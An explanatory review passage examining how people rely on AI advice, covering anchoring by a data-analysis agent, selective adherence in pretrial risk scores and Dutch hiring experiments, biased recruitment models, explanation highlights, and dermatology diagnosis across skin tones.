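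The strength of people's prior opinions probably explains some of the remaining difference. All officers in the police study would have trained for encounters with fleeing suspects, and most had dealt with real ones. The analysts knew the methods but not the farms. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German report on the trial, notes that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it.

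Prior opinion cannot fully explain the agent's influence. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This figure probably rests on few decisions, since analysts seldom gave their opinion first, and an opinion formed minutes earlier is easier to give up than one formed over years of police work. Still, IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 analysts, almost a third of whom had two years' experience or less, the trial could have missed a moderate protective effect.

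An experiment with estate agents, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives reason to doubt that experience offers much protection. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, yet manipulated listing prices influenced them as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

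It also matters whether a right answer exists. Both options in the analyst trial were defensible, so an analyst with no strong preference lost little by accepting the agent's choice. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of over-reliance do not apply to such choices, because there is no wrong advice to reject. Officers make many decisions of this kind, such as which of two suitable courses to offer a jobseeker. When the researchers did not assign the agent a preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Even if deferring can be sensible in each case, an agency whose officers all consulted such an agent could end up with a uniform policy that nobody had decided on.

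Experts may still defer to advice when a question has a right answer, such as whether cancer is present. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used automated detection. Six people are too few to show how common the problem is.

Conversation may have made the agent more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to their belief that AI can't be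 persuaded, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

This could help explain why so many analysts never challenged the agent. But everyone in Tomaino's studies had a conversation, so the comparison does not show that conversation persuades people more than a recommendation on a screen. Other differences could also have mattered: the analysts' agent wrote the code, explained its choices and typically had about an hour to influence them, whereas the police system made one recommendation per incident.

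For frontline officers, the evidence that prior opinion affects reliance is the most useful, because it suggests where they are likely to defer. A counsellor who has seen hundreds of similar jobseekers can compare the recommendation with their own view. They may have no view about someone with a rare combination of qualifications, health problems and family duties. The system may also have data on few comparable people, so officers could rely on it most in the cases where it is least reliable.

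## Do people treat the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns?

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches what one already believes, including a stereotype about a group. The police officers who trusted a recommendation more when it fitted their experience did something similar, but their beliefs were about how robbers escape. An officer who has never handled a similar case may still have opinions about the group the person involved belongs to. When people follow advice selectively because of beliefs about ethnicity or gender, their decisions can be uneven even if the system is even-handed. Researchers have found signs of this among online volunteers, but the effects are small or hard to separate from ordinary prejudice, and an experiment with Dutch civil servants found the reverse.

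### How even-handed advice leads to unequal decisions

Suppose an AI system checks the same number of benefit claims from group A and group B, and flags 100 claims in each group as possible fraud. In each group, 40 of the flagged claims are fraudulent and 60 are legitimate. Officers investigate 50% of the flagged claims from group A and 70% of those from group B, and within each group the rate is the same for fraudulent and legitimate claims.

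| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Warnings accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Fraudulent claims investigated | 20 | 28 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 30 | 42 |
| Share of investigations that were warranted | 40% | 40% |

The system is equally accurate for both groups, but 12 more honest people in group B face an investigation. In general, the extra burden is

*F* · (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)

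where *F* is the number of false alarms in each group and *s* is the share of warnings that officers accept. The last row of the table shows how an agency could miss the problem. If it only checks how often its investigations turn out to be warranted, it sees 40% for both groups. It would have to compare how often officers accept warnings about each.

When the recommendation is to offer something good, such as a training place, the harm comes from under-reliance. Officers who doubt a favourable recommendation more when it is for someone in group B will refuse more people in that group who should have been given a place.

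People can accept recommendations for one group more often than for another without using the advice selectively. Suppose a recruiter working without AI chooses the man from 60% of pairs made up of one man and one woman. An AI system then recommends men and women equally often, and each recommendation raises that applicant's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points. The recruiter follows 70% of the recommendations for men and 50% of those for women, which looks like selective adherence. But the advice has the same effect for men and women, and the man is still chosen 60% of the time overall. The difference in acceptance comes from the preference for men that the recruiter already had.

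If the recruiter instead gave men an extra 15 points when the AI recommended them, and women only five, the man would win 65% of the time, and the advice itself would widen the gap. Withdrawing the AI would help in this case but do nothing in the first, so the remedies differ. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know what people would have decided without the advice.

### Risk scores and the race of the defendant

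Some of the earliest experiments on this question concerned American courts' decisions about whether to keep defendants in jail until trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), online volunteers estimated defendants' risk with the help of an algorithm's score. Participants followed the score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one, according to the summary in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022).

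A larger experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, followed the same year. In its courtroom part, 1,156 online participants each read short profiles of 40 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would be arrested again or miss a court date. The model behind the risk score used the defendant's age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and any earlier failure to appear. It did not use race or gender, but participants saw both because judges see them too.

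Green and Chen measured how far the score moved each estimate with

influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

where *p* is the participant's estimate, *r* is the model's score and *b* is the average estimate for the same defendant from people who saw no score. If people without the score say 30%, the model says 50% and a participant says 40%, the influence is one half. The researchers then compared the average influence for Black and white defendants, separately for scores that pulled estimates up and scores that pulled them down. This comes close to the test that the recruiter example calls for, since any prejudice that people show without advice is already part of *b*.

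Participants responded to the scores in a racially biased way under every condition. This included one condition that listed the facts that had raised or lowered the score, and another that told participants after each estimate what the defendant had actually done.

The comparison is weakened by differences other than race between the Black and white defendants. In the sample participants saw, 67% of the Black defendants had been arrested before, compared with 38% of the white defendants. Someone who finds a high score more believable when the record is long would be influenced more often in Black defendants' cases, even without considering race. Profiles identical except for race would have ruled this out. The participants were also laypeople whose answers did not affect any defendant's freedom.

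Court records offer some evidence about how real judges use risk scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made the scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Judges there more often accepted low scores for white defendants and overrode similar scores for Black defendants. This is more worrying than any finding from online volunteers because the judges' decisions had real consequences. But judges know things about a defendant that a score leaves out, and neither race nor scores were assigned at random, so we can't tell from the records how much of the difference was due to race.

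### Three Dutch experiments with a teacher's name

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc avoided the problem of unequal records by changing only a name. In three experiments, participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written review and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. They read that the score was 95% accurate and came either from an algorithm or from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst review, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the review.

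The first experiment, with 605 members of the public, found that people did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Only 11.5% dropped the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, compared with 11.9% when it came from consultants. About four in five dropped the teacher with the worst review.

In the second experiment, half the participants saw the lowest score next to the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and the other half saw it next to a typical Dutch surname. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants. The analysis of the names includes only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

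| Share who dropped the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Members of the public, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across the consultants' and the algorithm's scores combined, 12.3% of participants from the public dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, while 8.6% dropped the Dutch teacher with the same score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people adhere selectively to both human and algorithmic advice. The statistical support is weak (p = .042 one-sided, .083 two-sided). Nearly all of the difference came from people who believed that consultants had produced the score, and the gap was only one percentage point when the score came from the algorithm.

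The difference between the two sources could be due to chance (p = .147), so the experiment doesn't show that an algorithm makes people fairer. It does count against the hypothesis Alon-Barkat and Busuioc set out to test, that an apparently neutral algorithm gives people an excuse to act on their prejudices. A gap of one point is very little evidence about AI advice in particular.

The design also cannot separate selective adherence from plain prejudice. No participant saw the names without scores, and the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, El Amrani, always had the lowest score. A participant who would have dropped El Amrani whatever the scores therefore counts as having followed the advice.

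The civil servants, by contrast, dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch teacher with the same score (5.0% versus 8.3%, p = .02). The direction was the same for both kinds of score. They were also less willing to follow an algorithm (4.8%) than consultants (8.6%).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal explains both results. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for closer inspection, and nationality was one of its inputs. Officials then checked those claims by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with a migration background, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. The national data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the civil servants answered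 the survey in February.

When the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them named the scandal. Among the 498 who did not know that public bodies used algorithms, the algorithm's score was not significantly less persuasive than the consultants' (6.9% and 8.8%). This reasonably supports the view that the scandal made people wary of algorithms. It does little to explain the effect of the teacher's name, because the civil servants were also more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher when consultants supplied the score.

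Nobody tested whether awareness of the scandal caused that leniency. Testing this would have required civil servants who answered before the scandal, or reminding a random half of them about it. Other explanations are possible. The civil servants belonged to a survey panel linked to the government and may have given the answer that looked best. Their professional training may have taught them to ignore a surname. They were also older than the public sample, averaging 55, and 71% were men. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider the first two explanations and find awareness more plausible, but say they cannot tell how long it would last.

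The reversal is also unequal treatment, because a Dutch teacher with a low score and an excellent review was more likely to lose her job than a Moroccan-Dutch teacher with the same file. If an agency relies on publicity about discrimination to correct its officers, their decisions may shift by an unknown amount, and the effect may wear off at an unknown rate.

### Recruiters and lenders with a fair or a discriminatory AI

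The advice itself may also favour one group, and many laws and policies assume that a human reviewer will notice this bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The professionals judged real applicants who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. From each pair, recruiters chose the person they thought had added up more sums, and bankers chose the one they thought had repaid more. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done.

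*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use a "fair" model based only on age, education, income and an interview score, and 477 to use a "generic" model that also included gender and nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For each applicant, participants saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers also told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

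The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they hardly relied on either. Even when a model favored one applicant as strongly as possible, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they would have agreed with the AI half the time without its advice, the advice determined about 10% of their choices, compared with 72% for the data analysts and their agent. Reliance on both models was so low that it could hardly have differed much between them. Those given the fair model did not rate it as fairer, although the researchers had told them that it was.

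This small influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model, they chose Italians less often. The generic model's effect on women is less clear because Gaudeul and colleagues describe it in two ways in their 2025 report. They write in the summary that it introduced a bias against women, but in the detailed results that it reduced the existing bias against men and reversed it into a bias against women only among male professionals. In both accounts, the advice moved choices towards men.

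The experiment can also test for selective adherence in the strict sense, because the professionals had stated their preferences beforehand and some of them decided without AI. Those who said they preferred women chose more women, and those who said they preferred Italians chose more Italians. These preferences mattered about as much with the fair model, the generic model or no model, so the AI did not amplify the bias, as with the recruiter who favours men by the same margin throughout.

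The conference paper nevertheless concludes that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. As the recruiter example shows, this can happen even if professionals don't use the advice selectively. The 2025 report gives contradictory results on nationality. According to one passage, the generic model moved Italian professionals further against Italian applicants, but according to another, it influenced Germans more than Italians. The overall comparison of preferences is therefore more reliable than the results for particular groups of professionals.

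The EU Policy Lab's earlier summary of the project, *Fair decision-making* (March 2024), gave a different impression. It said that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their discriminatory preferences. The final report confirms that reliance was low, but also says that both models shifted decisions and that people's own preferences had no more effect with AI than without it. The main result in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (January 2025) was that people were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems.

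The final results give an agency at least as much reason to worry about the tool as about officers overriding a fair one to suit their prejudices, because professionals who knew their model was discriminatory did not filter out its bias. A manager who read only the 2024 summary would worry about the overrides instead.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. An officer who holds no stereotype about a group may therefore still accept advice that disadvantages it, because the advice suits the organisation's aims.

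The report also summarises more hopeful research. Jussupow and colleagues found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI, which fits the awareness explanation for the Dutch civil servants. Avery and colleagues found that AI could help close a gender gap in recruitment, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs about the candidates, which suggests that advice that contradicts a stereotype can change some people's minds.

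### Do reasons reveal that a system is biased?

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment had a description of their model and grades for each characteristic. An explanation that shows the exact words behind a recommendation might be harder to overlook. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer they gave.

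The researchers trained two models, one limited to words connected with the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other to words that predicted gender, including "husband", "wife" and pronouns. They picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant received the same 14 recommendations. A third of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

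Eight of the recommendations were right. The other six followed a stereotype, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. If a rationale helps people catch biased advice, the gendered highlights should have helped them find these six errors.

People thought the system was less fair when it highlighted gendered words, rating its fairness at 2.54 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.53 when it highlighted job-related words. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, where two of the researchers worked, reports that people who saw gendered words also overrode 4.5 percentage points more of the system's recommendations than people who saw job-related words. But they rejected right and wrong recommendations alike. Accuracy was 58.0% with gendered highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 59.5% with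 none, and these differences could be due to chance.

Even so, the gendered highlights made error rates for women and men more equal. Without highlights, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to about 10 points. The job-related highlights widened the gap, because people became more willing to accept that a man was a professor, whether or not he was.

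The gap between subgroups did narrow, but not because participants judged better. Those who saw gendered words became more willing to overrule the label "teacher" for any woman. As a result, they correctly identified more women professors but also mislabelled some women teachers as professors. This narrowed the gap because the researchers had selected an AI whose mistakes all followed the stereotype. If the AI had made the opposite mistakes, the same reaction could have widened the gap.

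### Why a mention of gender is a poor sign of error

In this experiment, the highlighted words did not indicate whether a recommendation was right, because both models gave the same answers. Overriding recommendations because of those words is therefore like overriding them at random. The AI was right 57% of the time, so 100 extra overrides of this kind would change about 57 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 43 wrong ones. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the figures would be 80 and 20.

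Using gender can make a system fairer to the group that seems to be at risk. Suppose that, among equal numbers of women and men with the same criminal record, 20% of the women and 40% of the men reoffend. A model that doesn't know anyone's gender gives them all a risk of 30%, which is too high for the women. A model that uses gender gives the women 20%, but its rationale lists gender as a factor. An officer who took this as a sign of discrimination and overrode the women's scores would be rejecting the more accurate estimate. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which including a sensitive characteristic left women or Black people better off. Whether the law allows an agency to use the characteristic is a separate matter.

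An officer could still sensibly treat a mention of gender as a reason to check the other facts in the file. The participants in the experiment could have done this, since the whole biography was on the screen, but the warning made them more suspicious without making them better at the task.

### Why leaving gender out proves nothing

The job-related model has the opposite problem. Its highlights never contained an obviously gendered word, but on these biographies it made the same six stereotyped errors as the model built on gendered words. A biased recommendation can therefore come with an explanation that shows no obvious sign of bias. The matching errors don't show that the two models were equally biased in general, because the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed.

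When a model leaves out a attribute such as gender, other facts often act as proxies for it. The vocabulary of the gendered model included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which don't refer to gender but are strongly associated with it. A reader who saw "engineering" highlighted could easily take it for a fact about the job. Earlier research on the same collection of biographies found that errors remained unequal between men and women even after explicit indicators such as pronouns were removed. The fair model in the Joint Research Centre experiment was fair only in the sense that it excluded gender and nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried software that corrects bias, but could not get satisfactory results for both attributes at once. The model still used income, which often differs between men and women.

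A developer can also deliberately hide the use of a protected characteristic. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which researchers built misleading explanations by replacing sensitive features with acceptable ones that correlated with them. Their own results suggest that, by making a discriminatory system look fair, such explanations could lead people to accept many more of its recommendations. Participants who gave the system the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest, who were no better at picking out the errors.

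Removing a characteristic from the model doesn't hide it from the officer either. The risk scores in Green and Chen's courtroom experiment did not use race, but the unequal treatment arose because participants could read each defendant's race in the profile.

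## How can equally accurate advice widen the gap between two groups?

An unprejudiced officer can still decide less accurately about one group than another when the first group's cases are harder for the officer to judge. An AI system that is equally accurate for both groups may then help one of them more. Primary care doctors showed this pattern when diagnosing skin disease from photographs, although later evidence points weakly the other way.

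### The accuracy formula for two groups

The formula for final accuracy, *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*r*, applies to each group separately. In this invented example, the AI is right in 80% of cases for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (*a*) | 80% | 80% |
| Right decisions when the AI is right (*c*) | 95% | 90% |
| Right decisions when the AI is wrong (*r*) | 50% | 30% |
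| Right decisions overall | 86% | 78% |

Suppose officers working alone were right in 74% of group A's cases and 70% of group B's. Suppose also that AI advice, equally accurate for both groups, improved decisions about both but doubled the gap from four percentage points to eight. An agency that audited only the AI's accuracy would find no difference between the groups.

Officers could produce these figures without meaning to treat anyone differently. An employment counsellor who knows the local qualifications well will notice when a recommendation is wrong for someone who holds one. The same counsellor may not know what a foreign diploma is worth, and so may miss an error about its holder or doubt a correct recommendation.

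The gap between the groups is

*a*·(*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − *a*)·(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

In the example, right advice and wrong advice each contribute four points. Officers treat the two groups much more alike when the AI is right, but right advice is four times as common as wrong advice.

If the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and officers behaved as before, the gap would fall to just under six points. Even a perfect system would leave a gap of five points, more than the original four, because officers would still reject correct advice more often for group B. A more accurate AI would widen the gap if officers caught errors equally well for both groups but accepted correct advice ten points less often for group B. In that case, the gap would grow from 8 points at 80% accuracy to 9.5 at 95%.

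The agency could close the gap by making officers follow every recommendation. Decisions would then be 80% accurate for both groups, two points better for group B but six points worse for group A. Few people would call that an improvement, and officers could no longer correct the AI's errors.

### A prediction that ignores the group can preserve an officer's bias

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show a related problem. Leaving group membership out of a prediction can make the final decisions less fair, if fairness means that otherwise similar people get the same decision whatever their group.

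In this model, the decision-maker starts with a belief about each group's average and adjusts it after seeing a prediction. In an invented example, an officer scores jobseekers' prospects from 0 to 100. Otherwise similar members of groups A and B average 62 and 58, but the officer believes the averages are 70 and 50. A prediction that ignores the group gives 60 for everyone. The officer already expected an average of 60 across the two groups, so the prediction gives no information about the difference between them, and the scores stay at 70 and 50. A prediction that uses the group gives 62 and 58. If the officer gives this prediction and the original belief equal weight, the scores become 66 and 54.

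| Prediction | Gap if the agency uses the prediction directly | Gap if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 0 points | 20 points |
| Uses the group | 4 points | 12 points |

In the simplest version of the model, the officer's gap after seeing a prediction that uses the group is, on average,

*w*·*t* + (1 − *w*)·*b*

where *t* is the true difference between the groups, *b* is the difference the officer believes in, and *w* is the weight the officer gives the prediction. The more data the prediction rests on, the closer *w* comes to one and the closer the gap comes to the true difference. With a prediction that ignores the group, the gap stays at *b* however much data there is.

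This depends on the officer knowing what the prediction leaves out. An officer who took 60 for an estimate about the particular person might average it with their own estimate, giving 65 and 55. The gap would then be ten points, smaller than with the group-specific prediction. So the model shows that an agency can't infer the fairness of the decisions from the fairness of the predictions, but not that agencies should include group membership. It also leaves out any legal reasons against doing so.

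Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only people of the test-taker's gender. Participants who saw combined averages gave lower estimates for women than for men, although the women had done better. With separate averages, estimates for women and men did not differ measurably.

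The result fits the model's prediction, but the mechanism was different. Participants misunderstood how age and education related to maths performance among men and among women. They did not simply rate women below men with similar profiles, as people with a simple prejudice would. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary. Because the women had better scores, equal estimates may still have undervalued them.

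### Advice on light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested equally accurate advice on 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs from a set of 364 images covering 46 skin diseases, though eight diseases made up 78% of the images. About a third of the images showed dark skin, meaning the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin.

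For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the AI's answer was different, the doctor then saw the name of the disease it suggested and could ignore it, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis. The screen showed no reason or confidence figure. Groh and colleagues told doctors that the AI was "not perfectly accurate" but deliberately didn't tell them how accurate it was. They point out that doctors in practice may know that regulators have approved a tool without knowing how well it works on their own patients.

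Half the doctors, chosen at random, received suggestions from a system that was right on 47% of the images. The other half received suggestions from an improved version that was right on 84%. The researchers made it by replacing 65% of the first system's wrong answers with right ones. Both systems were about equally accurate for light and dark skin. On the eight main diseases, the first was 56% accurate for light skin and 58% for dark skin, and the second was 84% accurate for light skin and 82% for dark skin.

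The main analysis covers the first ten diagnoses by each of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors. Without AI, both groups were four percentage points less likely to list the right disease when the skin was dark. Advice from the weaker system greatly raised accuracy on the eight main diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, without → with AI | 27% → 36% | 13% → 22% |
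| Right disease on the list, without → with AI | 37% → 60% | 17% → 47% |

The same advice widened the gap in primary care doctors' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points, both for the leading diagnosis (p = .008) and for the whole list (p = .048). Before the advice, the gap for the leading diagnosis had been about three points. Their accuracy on dark skin still appears to have improved, since their average gain of nine points was larger than the increase in the gap.

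Among dermatologists, the gap did not grow measurably, but only a direct comparison can show whether the advice affected the two kinds of doctor differently. The difference favoured dermatologists by eight points for the whole list, which was statistically significant (p = .034), and by four points for the leading diagnosis, which could be chance (p = .227).

### Did doctors accept wrong suggestions or reject right ones?

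Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Many skin diseases look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. A doctor who has mostly seen the rash on light skin might not recognise when the AI is wrong to suggest another disease.

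But accepting wrong suggestions explains little of the wider gap. Doctors replaced a right leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Wrong suggestions can't have lowered accuracy measured on the doctor's whole list of diagnoses, because the researchers counted an answer as right if the correct disease was among the doctor's original diagnoses or was the suggestion the doctor had accepted.

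The wider gap on that measure must therefore come from correct suggestions that helped less often when the skin was dark. Primary care doctors may have rejected more of these suggestions, for instance because a brown rash did not look to them like Lyme disease. This fits the other half of the researchers' explanation, that generalists do not know what they can rule out. Alternatively, the AI's correct suggestions for dark skin may have come more often on images that the doctors had already diagnosed correctly, leaving less room for improvement. The published averages do not separate these possibilities. Either way, the problem seems to lie mainly in the formula's *c*, the decisions made when the AI is right, so an agency that looked only for over-reliance would miss it.

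The doctors' unaided diagnoses support the idea that familiarity matters. Primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Two thirds of primary care doctors said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients, compared with one third of dermatologists. Among dermatologists, neither the mix of patients nor the amount of training was significantly related to the accuracy gap between skin tones.

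The doctors weren't told how accurate the AI was, but they could learn something about its accuracy because they saw the correct diagnosis after every photograph. On the 236 images where both systems made the same prediction, primary care doctors changed their diagnoses 61% of the time with the better system and 54% with the weaker one, presumably because they had noticed how often the system was right on other images. But a doctor would have seen only about three images of dark skin among the first ten, far too few to learn whether the AI was equally reliable on light and dark skin.

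The position of one button affected accuracy more than many explanations have. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom of the screen instead of the top, doctors used it nine percentage points less often. This lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points among dermatologists and seven among primary care doctors. Groh and colleagues did not find that button order significantly changed the gap between skin tones.

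Like the primary care doctors, caseworkers handle a wide range of cases and may see few people from some groups. But they usually know more about a case than one photograph can show, and they rarely learn the right answer immediately after a decision. The experiment shows that equally accurate advice can widen a gap among trained professionals, but its five-point figure is not an estimate of the effect in a job centre.

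### Four displays, lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) added explanations and confidence figures to a similar task in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first of the two experiments, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of them. In the second, 153 primary care doctors typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images, with an AI system that was right about 79% of the time. The researchers focused on four diseases for which Groh and colleagues had found especially large differences between skin tones. Half the images in each experiment showed dark skin.

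Participants saw one of four displays, chosen at random. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others showed a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the prediction, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnostic AI's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to explain that prediction.

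Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. The next table shows the changes in percentage points for each display.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

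Written explanations thus helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, as the persuasion account of fluent reasons predicts. When Xu and colleagues tested right and wrong advice separately, neither difference from the simplest display was significant, but the combined pattern was (p = .032). On these figures, the written explanation gives better results overall than the simplest display if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

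Lay people were also poor at judging the explanations. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, written explanations raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps and nine more than similar images. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could be chance, so someone using such a tool at home would be spared some needless worry but would be hardly more likely to spot a cancer.

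### How much did medical expertise protect the doctors?

Without AI, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the simplest display, 21.6 with heatmaps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. The averages support this, but the differences between displays could easily be due to chance.

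That ranking may not hold for specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse with explanations and 22 showed no change.

Written explanations seemed to help Xu's doctors judge the accuracy of their own answers. Among doctors who saw them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor whose confidence is a good guide to accuracy can better tell when to ask for a second opinion, even if their diagnoses are no more accurate.

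Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the displays, but that accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one suggested by the AI has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The result therefore doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the doctors were resilient to the AI's errors, or Zewe's stronger claim that clinicians caught them.

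The researchers' measure of deference has a similar weakness, because it picks out people who know little about skin disease as well as people who defer. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right on an image that the AI got wrong, but each doctor saw only two or three such images. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting both wrong if they see two, and a 69% chance of getting all three wrong if they see three, even if they ignore the AI.

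This makes the evidence on expertise harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and the share labelled deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = .037). It was also 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease. Better knowledge may well protect people against wrong advice, but it would lower the share labelled deferential even if it did not change how they treated the AI. The same applies to the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own (65.8% against 72.5%).

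### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

Half the participants diagnosed each image alone and then saw the AI's advice. The others saw the advice first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way, among both lay people (p = .650) and doctors (p = .572).

More people counted as deferential when the advice came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points across the displays. Among doctors, it was largest with written explanations, at 19 points before adjusting for differences between participants and 12 points after. None of the adjusted increases was statistically significant.

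The abstract of the 2025 version nevertheless states that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The abstract of the published article, as listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The experiment therefore only weakly supports having officers decide first as a remedy.

### Did the gap between skin tones really shrink?

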